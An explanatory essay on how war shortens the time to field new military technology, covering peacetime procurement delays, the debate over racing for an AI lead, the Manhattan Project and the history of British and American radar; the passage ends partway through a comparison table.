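# How war changes the time it takes to field new military technology

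## What is a fielding lag, and what argument rests on it?

A fielding lag is the time between a workable prototype, or a product already on sale, and its regular use by fighting units. Before units can use a new technology, someone has to decide that the force needs it, find the money, test it, buy it in quantity and teach people to fight with it. For large weapons in rich countries at peace, the lag often runs to a decade or more. It has lately become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. The argument is that if armed forces absorb new tools slowly, a country that is ahead in AI may gain little military power from its lead for years, and so has less reason to hurry. However, most of the evidence for slowness comes from peacetime, and a military lead matters most in a war.

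### The stages, and where the clock starts

The path from an idea to a military effect has roughly seven stages, though they overlap and projects often return to earlier ones. Research shows that something is possible. A prototype shows that a device or program can do the job, at least in favourable conditions. Requirement and funding, which outsiders tend to forget, come next. In the United States, a military service formally states what it needs, and Congress votes the money, usually a year at a time. Testing follows, and American law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions. First use is the system's first appearance in combat, often in small numbers. Scale-up is the growth to numbers large enough to affect a campaign. Integration means changing training, organisation, tactics and supply so that the force uses the technology well.

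Writers on civilian technology use a coarser scheme. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on his work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. For example, a large language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last and is the civilian stage most similar to integration.

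Anyone who quotes a fielding lag has to say which events mark its start and end. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study by former US Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026), traces the history of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. The program began in 2011 with an urgent operational need, a formal request from forces in the field for equipment faster than normal procurement supplies it. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman the contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. After six more years of development and safety assessments, it was cleared for operations in 2019, but in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. The lag was one year from contract to first flight, or eight years from the request to clearance, and the aircraft was arguably never really fielded.

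The range is wider still for drones as a class. Ukraine can now test and approve a new uncrewed system in as little as two weeks. The US Army first paired drones with crewed helicopters in Iraq in 2006, and the brigade's commander told Steckler that the pairing raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing a normal part of its aviation, using an ageing drone that could not keep up with the helicopters, and it gave up in 2025. The two-week figure covers only testing and approval, for aircraft cheap enough to discard if they perform poorly, while the nineteen years from 2006 to 2025 cover the time from first use to the end of an attempt at integration that never succeeded.

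Radio shows the same thing over a longer period. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work on electricity is important to the argument about AI, give separate dates for a technology's introduction into a force, its first use in war and its widespread adoption. The table gives their dates for radio from *Engines of Power* (2021).

| | Radio at sea | Radio in aircraft |
|---|---|---|
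| Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 1888 |
| First military introduction | 1900 (British fleet) | 1916–18 |
| First use in war | 1904–05 (Russo-Japanese War) | First World War, to little effect |
| Widespread adoption | 1914 (Royal Navy) | 1938 (German air force) |

A fielding lag starts with a workable device, and Hertz's experiment did not produce a radio set that a ship could use. Radio reached a fleet twelve years after the experiment and was in use throughout an air force after fifty, but both counts start too early. The fourteen years between the first British installations and the Royal Navy's rather patchy global network are closer to what the term means.

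Software adds a complication because it keeps changing after the force has it. The time between versions of a fielded system is its update cycle, and a system can have a short update cycle but a long fielding lag. An AI company may ship a new version every few weeks to a navy that has not yet decided whether to use the old one. Something close to this happened in 2024, when US warships were fighting Houthi forces from Yemen. A defence official told Steckler in an interview that one captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

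### How long it takes in peacetime

The best regular measurements come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the average time for a major American programme to deliver its first capability has risen to just over 12 years. GAO counts from the start of the programme to "initial operational capability", usually the point at which some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that have reached this point took 132 months on average, and the 17 that have not are scheduled to take 149. The mean for the two groups together is nearer eleven and a half years, so "eleven or twelve years" is a safe summary. GAO leaves out six programmes so badly delayed that they have no new date, and it expects the average to rise.

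GAO's figure covers a slightly different period from a fielding lag. GAO counts from the start of a programme, possibly years before anything works, so the figure overstates how long a finished product would wait. But it stops counting when the first units have the system, which leaves out scale-up and most of integration. The figure also comes from the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, such as submarines, missiles and satellites, and there is no reason to expect a small drone to take as long as a submarine.

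The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, which it intends programmes to complete in five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, and many of them then struggled to get their technology ready in time. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. Part of the twelve-year average is therefore time spent finishing the engineering, and a military that bought only mature technology would have a shorter average.

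THAAD, a missile defence system that now protects American and partner forces in the Middle East, is often cited as an example of delay, but it has the same ambiguity. The contract dates from 1992, testing began in 1995, and the first system was fielded in 2008, sixteen years after the contract. Failed tests took up years of that interval, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. For much of that time, the bureaucracy had no finished weapon to delay. Measured from when THAAD first worked reliably, its fielding lag was much shorter than sixteen years.

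Replicator is a better test because the Pentagon was mostly buying systems that already existed. It announced the initiative in August 2023, aiming to field several thousand uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months, and drew openly on Ukraine's use of cheap drones in large numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. The Pentagon has released little detail, so that count comes from officials' statements: one former official in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, and several current and former officials in a report by the trade news site DefenseScoop (2025). Steckler writes that most of the delivered systems were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while many of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

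Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy when Steckler asked them what had gone wrong. The initiative had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Two separate offices were responsible for the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. Steckler also blames a weak industrial base and notes that the drones reached units without any new doctrine on how to fight with them. The analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned a House committee in October 2023 that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of such a timetable, except in limited cases outside the normal rules. Replicator still got hundreds of systems to units in two years, which is quick by the Pentagon's standards, but it then failed to scale up.

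### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

Steckler gives another example of delay that involves almost no technology. The US Army began work on a new physical fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, after pilot programs, revisions and intervention by Congress. The process took twelve years, about as long as GAO finds for a major weapon.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has a theory of adoption capacity that fits cases like this. It holds that a force needs both money and organisational change to adopt an innovation, and that neither substitutes well for the other. Rich states have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits into existing units. If it is cheap but disrupts careers, ranks and habits, a rich force can fail to adopt it while a poorer one with less to rearrange succeeds. The Army's attempt to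 pair drones with helicopters had hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, but the Army was unwilling to treat the drone as more than an accessory for pilots.

Ding extends the argument from single forces to rivalry between states. He calls it an "innovation fallacy" to judge a country's prospects by what it invents. He argues that a state's capacity to spread a technology decides whether the state gains a transformative military advantage from it.

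Ding and Dafoe's paper makes the fullest historical case for this view of AI by comparing it with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses almost everywhere, and bring most of their benefits when other things change around them. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the factory, so electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s, although the first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s. Ding and Dafoe find a similar delay in armed forces, for similar reasons. The US Navy could have had radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. If AI spreads at electricity's pace, counting from the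 deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe admit that this timeline could be too slow. There is some evidence that each general-purpose technology pays off sooner than the one before, and they warn against generalising far from a single case. They also measure about the longest interval anyone could choose, the four or five decades from an invention to its spread through an entire force. That interval contains many separate fielding lags, some of them short. After French forces used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, other armies and navies took them up quickly. Submarines, which Ding and Dafoe treat as a narrower technology, went from the first modern boat in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies by 1913. A guidance module for a drone or a program that sorts intelligence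 reports may well spread more like submarines than like electricity, even if AI as a whole takes decades to spread through everything an army does.

### The slow-integration argument

Out of these materials one can build an argument about whether states should race to be first in AI. In premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A technology adds to military power only after forces have integrated it. Inventing or owning it is not enough.
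2. Integration takes armed forces many years, largely because of organisation, money, training and trust, which do not improve at the pace of the technology.
3. AI will follow this pattern.
4. A lead in AI itself is short: a rival will have something comparable within months or a few years.
5. So the date on which a country reaches an AI capability matters less than how fast and how well its forces take it up, and a short lead brings little military advantage soon.
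6. Racing for such a lead, which means hurrying development at the expense of caution for fear that a rival will get there first, has real costs. A short lead is therefore a weak reason to race.

Horowitz, Ding, Dafoe and Steckler all say that a force has to integrate a technology before it benefits much from it, and hardly anyone in this literature disputes this. Steckler also documents slow integration at length, though he limits the claim to peacetime and small wars.

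In *The Case for Caution*, Morgan Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, goes further and defends the slowness. He points to the "Pentomic" reorganisation of the 1950s, when the US Army rebuilt its units around tactical nuclear weapons that proved politically unusable. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. Future Combat Systems, a later plan for automated and uncrewed formations, cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled. Plummer thinks AI is still too unreliable in combat conditions to justify a third attempt of this kind. However, he is writing about how to organise an army and does not discuss a race between states.

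Ding and Dafoe argue that AI will be like earlier technologies for armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same claim for civilian life in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay behind the slides, which holds that adoption in safety-critical fields trails technical capability by decades. The essay sets military AI aside, though people sometimes cite it as if it covered armies too. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University ties the argument about speed to economic effects, which require companies to build products, change how people work and get through regulation. Some of these sources of delay have military counterparts and some may not, so applying the essay to war needs a separate justification.

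Writers disagree about how short a lead in AI would be. In 2018 Horowitz described a scenario in which commercial firms keep driving AI development, their advances spread quickly to armed forces around the world, and first-mover advantages become hard to keep. He also gave reasons why this might not happen, including the cost of computing power. Ding and Dafoe doubt that laggards catch up so easily. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, yet ten years later one of its two main armies at Tannenberg had twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines, because the country had almost no electrical industry. On their theory, a short lead in the best model matters little, but a lasting lead in engineers, firms and infrastructure could matter a great deal.

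Slow integration also does not necessarily make a lead less valuable, which is often overlooked. Suppose one country reaches an AI capability six months before its rival, and each then takes ten years to integrate it. The leader's forces still have it six months earlier, so the advantage is delayed but no smaller. The leader loses its advantage if the rival integrates the capability faster by more than the length of the lead. If the rival needs only nine years, for example, its forces are ready six months before the leader's. With lags as long as those GAO reports, a one-year difference between two armed forces would not be surprising.

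The verdict on racing goes beyond what Ding and Dafoe, Plummer or Steckler argue. Steckler draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He wants the United States to start integration now because it takes so long.

The main objection to this argument is that its premises describe peacetime. GAO's average, THAAD and Replicator come from a country that was at peace or fighting limited wars, which don't threaten the state's survival and leave most of its economy on a peacetime footing. Steckler himself expects that a total war with an equal would lower most, but not all, of the barriers he describes. In a total war, the state is fighting for survival and redirects its economy and institutions to the war. Ukraine's two-week approvals replaced a process that took one to two years before the 2022 invasion.

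Even in the history of electricity, some military adoption came with war. It took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to make the US Navy run on radio. The naval officer Bradley Fiske called for a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the country got one in 1898, during the war with Spain. In a conversation that Lawfare published, Scott Sullivan argues more generally that AI may spread slowly through civilian life while armed forces work under different conditions: strategic competition rewards speed, others often bear the consequences, and secrecy limits oversight.

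Supporters of this objection would say that governments want a lead in AI mainly for a war or a crisis, so the lag that matters is the one they would face then. If war cuts integration from ten years to one, the differences in integration time between rival forces probably shrink too, and slow institutions might not cancel out a six-month head start.

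## Which causes of delay does war remove?

War could cut a ten-year lag to one year only if it shortened nearly every stage, and it would reduce some causes of delay far more than others. Steckler sorts the causes in the US military into eight barriers and considers what would happen to six of them if a total war with a rival such as China began tomorrow. His views on the other two, integration and oversight, come from other parts of the study. He expects political quarrels to end within weeks, while shortages of some components could last for years. He bases all these forecasts mainly on the Second World War and Ukraine, and he puts no numbers on them.

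### The eight barriers

War would probably remove political obstacles first. American weapons programmes depend on Congress, whose members have interests of their own. The Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drones for more than a decade, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. When Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, asked a House subcommittee for money to experiment with, its members wanted a line-by-line account of how he would spend it. Steckler expects a major war to end such disputes in its first weeks. He also thinks that an enemy visibly using AI against Americans would silence most domestic opposition to military AI, though partisan disputes could return if the war dragged on.

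Bureaucratic delay would shrink at about the same time. Each cost overrun or failed programme led to new rules, and officials learned that it was safest to follow them. In a war for survival, being late becomes more dangerous than skipping a procedure. The US government set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor and gave it sweeping authority over industry, and Steckler thinks similar powers would remove most of the obstacles that held back Replicator. Some procedures are useful, however. When the Pentagon abolished its notoriously slow requirements process in 2025, it also lost a way of telling manufacturers what the forces needed.

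Military culture would take longer to change. Senior officers have built their careers on particular aircraft, ships and tactics. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would take money from crewed aircraft. Steckler expects commanders to cling to familiar equipment at the start of a war and give it up once the consequences are clear. He points to Ukraine, where some senior leaders at first looked down on FPV drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by camera, usually into the target. Front-line units eventually overcame this resistance, but by then Russia had gained an early advantage.

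Testing is slow because a force needs to know that a weapon works and will not endanger its own side. It accounts for about 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft, according to a RAND estimate that Steckler cites. Delay does more harm in war, so he expects testing to speed up considerably, but only to a point, because no commander will accept equipment that puts friendly troops at too much risk. He therefore expects a force in a hurry to buy large numbers of simple, human-piloted drones rather than sophisticated autonomous ones.

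War's effect on technical problems is harder to predict. The best object-recognition software that can run on a drone's own processor performs roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory version, because a small aircraft cannot carry much computing power or a large battery. Developers also lack data from real battlefields. War would bring money and talented engineers and produce some of the missing data, but Steckler doubts that extra resources would solve the hardest problems.

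He is more pessimistic about industry. Factories would expand, but American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and increasingly for older types of chip. Replacing those supplies takes years.

Steckler thinks integration may be the hardest barrier. Someone has to decide which units get the new equipment, teach people to use and trust it, and keep hundreds of drones from jamming or colliding with one another. War gives everyone a reason to do this work but leaves less time for it, and he expects the work to remain very complex even when the need is urgent.

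Oversight covers the human approvals that a mission requires, especially before anyone uses lethal force. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The United States was at war in both places, so war alone evidently does not remove this delay, which depends on the rules that leaders choose. Steckler expects that some procedures will speed up but that commanders will keep their authority over the use of force unless a war becomes much larger and faster than any so far. Unlike the other barriers, oversight mostly adds minutes or hours to a mission. It lengthens the fielding lag only when doubts about approval keep a system out of service.

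### How war speeds up the work

During the Second World War, the United States tried to speed up military research through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, the office paid civilian scientists and companies to work on weapons and military medicine. Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstruct how it worked in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. They warn that some of the evidence comes from people who ran the office and had reasons to want it remembered well.

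The war gave the office both money and authority. Its annual budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. Bush had direct access to President Roosevelt and could approve urgent requests on the spot. His staff could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always started work with only a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contracts set a general goal and left the method to the researchers. Many ordinary obstacles remained, however. The Naval Research Laboratory treated Bush's organisation as a competitor, and several companies refused to sign until the government gave them first rights to patent their inventions.

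The office also drew on people who would normally have been doing other work. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, its research had involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, so the expectation of war was enough to bring them in. In calmer times, such people can refuse military work. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google soon announced that it would not renew the contract.

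Most of the recruits worked on applying existing science. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis. On this view, part of the apparent speed of wartime development comes from using knowledge gained in peacetime, and a country that had neglected its science would get less from the same increase in funding.

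War can also take resources away from new weapons. British scientists made important early contributions to the theory of the atomic bomb, but Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official American history. The United States had the resources, partly because its factories were out of the enemy's reach. A serious threat speeds up a programme only if the country has people and materials to spare for it.

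Tolerance of failure matters most for cheap equipment. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This attitude helps explain Ukraine's two-week approvals, but it would be reckless with an air-defence missile that has to protect a city.

Combat also gives developers feedback that no test range can match, because a real enemy is trying to defeat the equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes continuous experimentation by both sides in the war in Ukraine. For example, Russia used Starlink satellite links to fly drones under live control at ranges once associated with strategic weapons, until Ukraine restricted Russia's access in February 2026. Forces that only watch a war benefit less. *Adaptation War* (2025), a report by the American think tank SCSP, finds that Western institutions still take too long between recognising a problem and spreading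 a solution.

### Five routes at once

In the atomic bomb programme, American officials paid for later steps before earlier ones were finished, and built factories before they had chosen a single design. Peacetime managers usually like to do these things in sequence.

A bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and in early 1942 nobody had made nearly that much of either. There were five possible ways to do it. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, by spinning it in centrifuges, passing it as a gas through a very fine barrier, or sorting its atoms with electromagnets. The other two would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium in a reactor, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

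On 14 May 1942 Conant wrote to Bush that all five seemed about equally likely to succeed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account of the project, gives the reasoning. Pushing every route to production would commit the country to spending $500 million, but dropping any one of them might cause a serious delay, and the Germans might already be ahead. For comparison, OSRD spent $536 million on all its research and development, from radar to malaria drugs, by the middle of 1946. Nine days after Conant's memo, the committee in charge recommended taking every method to the pilot-plant stage and planning for full production. Its members could not pick a front-runner, as *The Manhattan Project* explains. (That history counts four methods because it treats the two kinds of pile as one.)

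Some invented numbers show why this made sense. Suppose each route has an independent 40 per cent chance of working in time. A programme that pursues only one route then has a 60 per cent chance of failing, while a programme that pursues all five has about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵), because every route would have to fail. The real routes competed for the same scientists and materials, so they were less independent than this and the true benefit was probably smaller.

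The officials also overlapped the stages within each route. In November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge and sent the pile and the two remaining separation methods directly to full scale, without pilot plants. Physicists in Chicago did not achieve the first controlled chain reaction, on which the pile depended, until 2 December, and their experimental pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Chicago laboratory had been working towards large-scale production all along, assuming that the earlier steps would succeed.

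Such methods cost a lot of money, and they can also take resources from other war work. Bush and Conant told the president in June 1942 that the programme could not move quickly without diverting scientists and scarce materials. Rival efforts can also delay each other. OSRD backed research on synthetic penicillin while other officials were asking companies to build plants to grow the natural kind. Gross and Sampat note that the companies allegedly held back because they feared a synthetic drug would make their plants worthless. The synthetic programme did not succeed during the war, so any such delay brought no benefit.

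### What different speed-ups add up to

How much these changes shorten a fielding lag depends on which stages get faster. The numbers in the table are invented, but they roughly follow Steckler's view of which barriers would be reduced the most.

| Stage | Peacetime years | Speed-up in war | Wartime years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and funding | 2 | 20 times | 0.1 |
| Development | 3 | 3 times | 1.0 |
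| Testing | 2 | 10 times | 0.2 |
| Production and training | 3 | 1.5 times | 2.0 |
| Total | 10 | about 3 times | 3.3 |

The total wartime lag is the sum of the stages' peacetime lengths, each divided by its speed-up. Paperwork moves twenty times faster and testing ten times faster, but the whole process is only about three times faster. Production and training take up 30 per cent of the peacetime lag but about 60 per cent of the wartime one. Even if requirements, development and testing took no time, two years would remain, so reforming those stages could not make the process more than five times faster than in peacetime.

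Further gains therefore have to come from the slow stages, production and training. Speeding these up by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 would save six months, while raising the speed-up in requirements and funding from a factor of 20 to 40 would save less than three weeks. A government that has already suspended its procurement rules should put its effort into factories and instructors.

The sum applies only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. If production and training begin halfway through wartime development, 0.6 years after the start, and still take two years, the force is ready after 2.6 years instead of 3.3. Testing then happens while the factory is running, and could take up to a year and a half without delaying the finishing date, provided that it found nothing wrong. When stages overlap, the lag is the length of the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another,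 and speeding up anything outside that chain saves no time.

Overlap is risky because the tests may reveal a serious fault after production has started. In the example, testing ends 1.3 years after the start, when production has been under way for more than eight months. If a fault forces production and training to start again, the force is ready after 3.3 years, plus any time needed for a redesign. That is no later than under the step-by-step plan, but eight months of production have been wasted. Peacetime programmes run the same risk when they build before a technology is mature. The risk is more worthwhile in war because saving seven or eight months is much more valuable, even though mistakes are no cheaper to correct.

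### The case for innovating in peacetime

To train people on a new weapon, a force has to know what to teach them, and it may not know how best to use the weapon. The table leaves out this problem and shows training only as something a force can do faster. The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1994) that peacetime is often the better time to work out how to use a new weapon.

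Rosen writes about major innovation, which he defines as a change in how one of a force's main combat arms fights, or the creation of a new arm. He counts improvement at an existing mission only as reform. In peacetime, respected senior officers can form a theory of the next war, test it in war games, and then create careers for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. The US Navy developed carrier aviation this way between the world wars. The process is slow because the younger officers have to rise to command before the change is secure.

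War brings urgency but poor information, and it is much easier to see whether a weapon hits its target than whether the hits are winning the war. Rosen gives three examples. In the First World War, the British army was slow to see the value of the tank, and did so only when it began to judge attacks by its own casualties instead of by ground gained. American submarine crews changed their tactics quickly in the war against Japan, largely because the Navy replaced their captains with younger, more aggressive ones, but the Navy was late to understand how the sinkings were affecting Japan's economy. American planners who chose bombing targets in Germany relied on bad data about the ball-bearing industry and took too long to recognize how important oil was.

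Rosen accepts that war has advantages, which Haelig summarises in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*. A force can test its ideas in the conditions they are meant for, and losses bring new officers into command sooner. But Rosen worries that a force may need most of the war to learn what to measure, collect the information and reorganise, and by then the outcome may be settled. This concern is about integration, so it is compatible with contracts, testing and even factories moving much faster in wartime. Rosen and Steckler therefore disagree less than they seem to.

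In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues that the limits Rosen described applied to how fast armed forces could change before the digital age. He says commercial technology, instant communication and constant feedback from the front have since lifted those limits. Ukrainian units first used shop-bought drones as a makeshift answer to Russia's larger numbers. Small units and volunteers tried out tactics, and the successful ones attracted money and official support. In February 2024, about two years into the full-scale war, Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces.

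Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "innovation". *Adaptation Under Fire*, a book on how armies change in wartime, reserves the word for peacetime and calls wartime change "adaptation", according to Diplomatic Courier's review. Under that definition, no war could provide a counterexample to the idea that innovation takes decades. Rosen's definition allows for wartime innovation, so Ukraine is a fair test of his theory. Its new branch, built around a new kind of weapon, meets his standard and is a strong counterexample.

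It is less clear how far Ukraine's example generalises. Ukraine started with drones that civilian companies were already selling, so much of the slow work was done before 2022. It had also been fighting Russia and Russian-backed forces since 2014. Local experiment also had drawbacks. The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, reports that by 2025 Ukraine's decentralised system had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems", while Russia had become better at spreading successful solutions. The American Security Project, a think tank in Washington, warns the United States against copying Ukraine's methods without considering how to make good local ideas standard across a force.

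Rosen's point about time now looks too strong for equipment that is cheap, commercially available and already working, at least when a country is fighting for survival. His point about information holds up better. Zhuiko cites a NATO official's estimate that by 2024 Ukrainian drones had disrupted up to 15 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity. The estimate measures damage, as did the Allied reports of ball-bearing factories hit. A faster data link can deliver such a figure within minutes, but commanders still have to work out whether the damage is bringing the war closer to an end.

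## How fast was radar fielded, and how much of the work came before the war?

Radar is a good case for measuring how much time these methods save, because dates survive for most stages of two systems. Britain built the first, a chain of coastal stations, in peacetime and had part of it working nearly two years before the Battle of Britain began in August 1940. The second, microwave radar, used shorter radio waves and could fit into an aircraft. It depended on a British wartime invention. It went from its first flight test to combat in about 13 months, though nine of those months passed before the United States entered the war.

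### How radar works

A radar set sends out a burst of radio waves, often only a millionth of a second long, and waits for the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. An object 1,000 yards away returns an echo after about six millionths of a second. A narrow beam also gives the direction, because the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target. The antenna width needed for a given beam is proportional to the wavelength. For a beam about six degrees wide, 1.5-metre waves need an antenna some 15 metres across, while 10-centimetre waves need one of only a metre, which an aircraft can carry. The difficulty was generating enough power at such short wavelengths. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official American report of 1945, no known generator gave more than about a hundredth of what radar needed.

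### Britain's warning chain

In 1928 a committee of British military scientists still thought that the only way to detect aircraft with any hope of success was to listen for them. Germany's rearmament made the question urgent, and in late 1934 the Air Ministry set up a new committee under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, suggested using radio echoes. The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year, and on 13 May 1935 a handful of scientists and assistants began work at Orfordness, a disused airfield on the Suffolk coast. By the end of July they could detect a known aircraft at 39 miles. These dates come from the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). The first photographic record of a detection, reproduced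 with Watson-Watt's *British Radar in WW2*, dates from 24 July. It also shows aircraft the experimenters had not planned to find.

Turning this into a defence took much longer. The team had the outline of a coastal chain by the autumn, and in 1936 work began on five stations about 25 miles apart to protect the Thames estuary. The RAF took over the first, at Bawdsey, in May 1937, according to the History Learning Site. Three of the five took part in an air exercise that year, which went well enough to help secure the chain's future, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. RAF crews were operating all five by March 1938, and the stations went into continuous operation that September, when the Munich crisis made war with Germany look likely. The original chain grew to 21 stations between Southampton and the Tyne. Fighter Command was still extending its cover to the western sea approaches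 in 1941, according to an official despatch in The Gazette.

Operators at a single radar station could locate some aircraft only roughly. Someone then had to combine the reports from several stations and direct fighters to the right place in time. At Tizard's urging, a small team of RAF officers and one scientist began work on this at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936, while the first stations were still under construction. Their trials lasted between eighteen months and two years and produced the interception technique that Fighter Command used in 1940. Meanwhile, scientists from Bawdsey developed the filter room, where staff merged the stations' reports into a single picture. This was one of the first pieces of operational research. Historians mostly credit the wider system to Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, but Katharine Campbell argues that other officers deserve more credit than they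 get, including her father, Sholto Douglas, who coordinated the first interception experiments.

This early start mattered because the equipment was fairly crude. British sets were in many ways inferior to German ones, in the judgement of the RAF history site Air of Authority, but the organisation around them was better. The stations faced out to sea, so they lost sight of raiders that crossed the coast, as RAF Museum's *RADAR* points out. Fighters also needed new radios to hear their controllers, and controllers needed a device that identified friendly aircraft. The Joint Board thought the radios did as much to win the Battle of Britain as all the radar put together. (The board was writing in wartime and could be generous to its own side. It repeats the claim that the Germans lost 185 aircraft on 15 September 1940, about three times the real number.)

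The United States developed much the same technology under less pressure. Its navy, its army and private companies worked largely separately in the 1930s because nobody saw a pressing need to combine their work, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. In June 1936 the Naval Research Laboratory showed officials that it could detect aircraft with radar, and the Navy ordered its first six sets from a manufacturer 40 months later. Britain took 38 months to get from detection at 39 miles to five stations in continuous operation. The American engineers had a harder job because their set had to fit on a ship, but the Joint Board also attributed Britain's faster pace to the immediate threat. Both countries were at peace, so fear of war rather than war itself explains this part of the difference.

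### Wartime microwave radar

In early 1940 researchers at the University of Birmingham, working for the Admiralty, built the cavity magnetron, a small metal block with hollow chambers in which electrons generate microwaves strong enough for radar. Britain could not mass-produce it, according to the American Physical Society. In September Tizard led a mission to Washington to exchange military secrets, and the magnetron was its most important cargo. In a test on 6 October, the magnetron, which was the size of a bar of soap, produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022).

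An American committee had been studying microwaves since July without a good source of power. Six days after the test, it was talking with the British visitors about a radar for night fighters and another to aim anti-aircraft guns. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to host a laboratory, which its founders named the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. Research began there on 10 November 1940.

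The laboratory got its first echoes in January 1941, and on 10 March a rough working set flew in a B-18, a twin-engined bomber. The designers had meant the set to find other aircraft, but it was extremely good at finding ships and submarines. In May a different set went to sea on an old destroyer, the *Semmes*, but the armed forces received no microwave set for operational use that year.

Shortly after Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces asked for ten B-18s fitted with handmade microwave radar sets. By April 1942 the squadron flying them was hunting submarines off the American east coast, the first in any service to do so with microwave radar. A laboratory prototype went to Britain for trials in March 1942, and 15 more sets followed during the year. A British version entered service in February and March 1943. Production lines were delivering sets for the US Navy from January 1943.

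By the spring of 1943 there were enough airborne radar sets to affect the war at sea. The Allies sank nearly 100 German submarines between May and July, about two-thirds of them from the air. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits airborne radar with the turnaround, noting that submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943. That comparison probably overstates radar's effect, because November 1942 was a very bad month and the Allies had since also gained escort carriers and better anti-submarine weapons.

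The H2S radar used microwaves to draw a rough map of the ground, so that bombers could find a town at night or through cloud. In November 1941 British researchers flew an experimental set with its beam tilted downwards and saw separate echoes from features on the ground. Officials did not want the Germans to recover the magnetron, a valve that is very hard to destroy, from a crashed bomber, so the developers tried another kind of valve, the klystron. It was too weak, and by August 1942 they had gone back to the magnetron. By Christmas, 50 sets were finished, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

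By the end of 1942, some squadrons of the Pathfinder Force, which marked targets for other bombers, had H2S radar but still needed permission to use it over Germany. Bernard Lovell, who worked on the project, recalls in *Using H2S operationally for the first time* that permission came in January 1943. The first raid followed on 30 January, against Hamburg. Thirteen aircraft took off with H2S, and six reached the target with their sets working. By the end of February 1944, 23 squadrons of the main bomber force had H2S or were converting to it.

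### How the intervals compare

The table starts each count at the first successful test. "In use" means continuous operation for the coastal chain and first use in combat for the other two.

| | First working test | In use | Large enough to affect a campaign | Months from test to use | Months from use to campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coastal chain | July 1935 | September 1938 | August 1940 | 38 | 23 |
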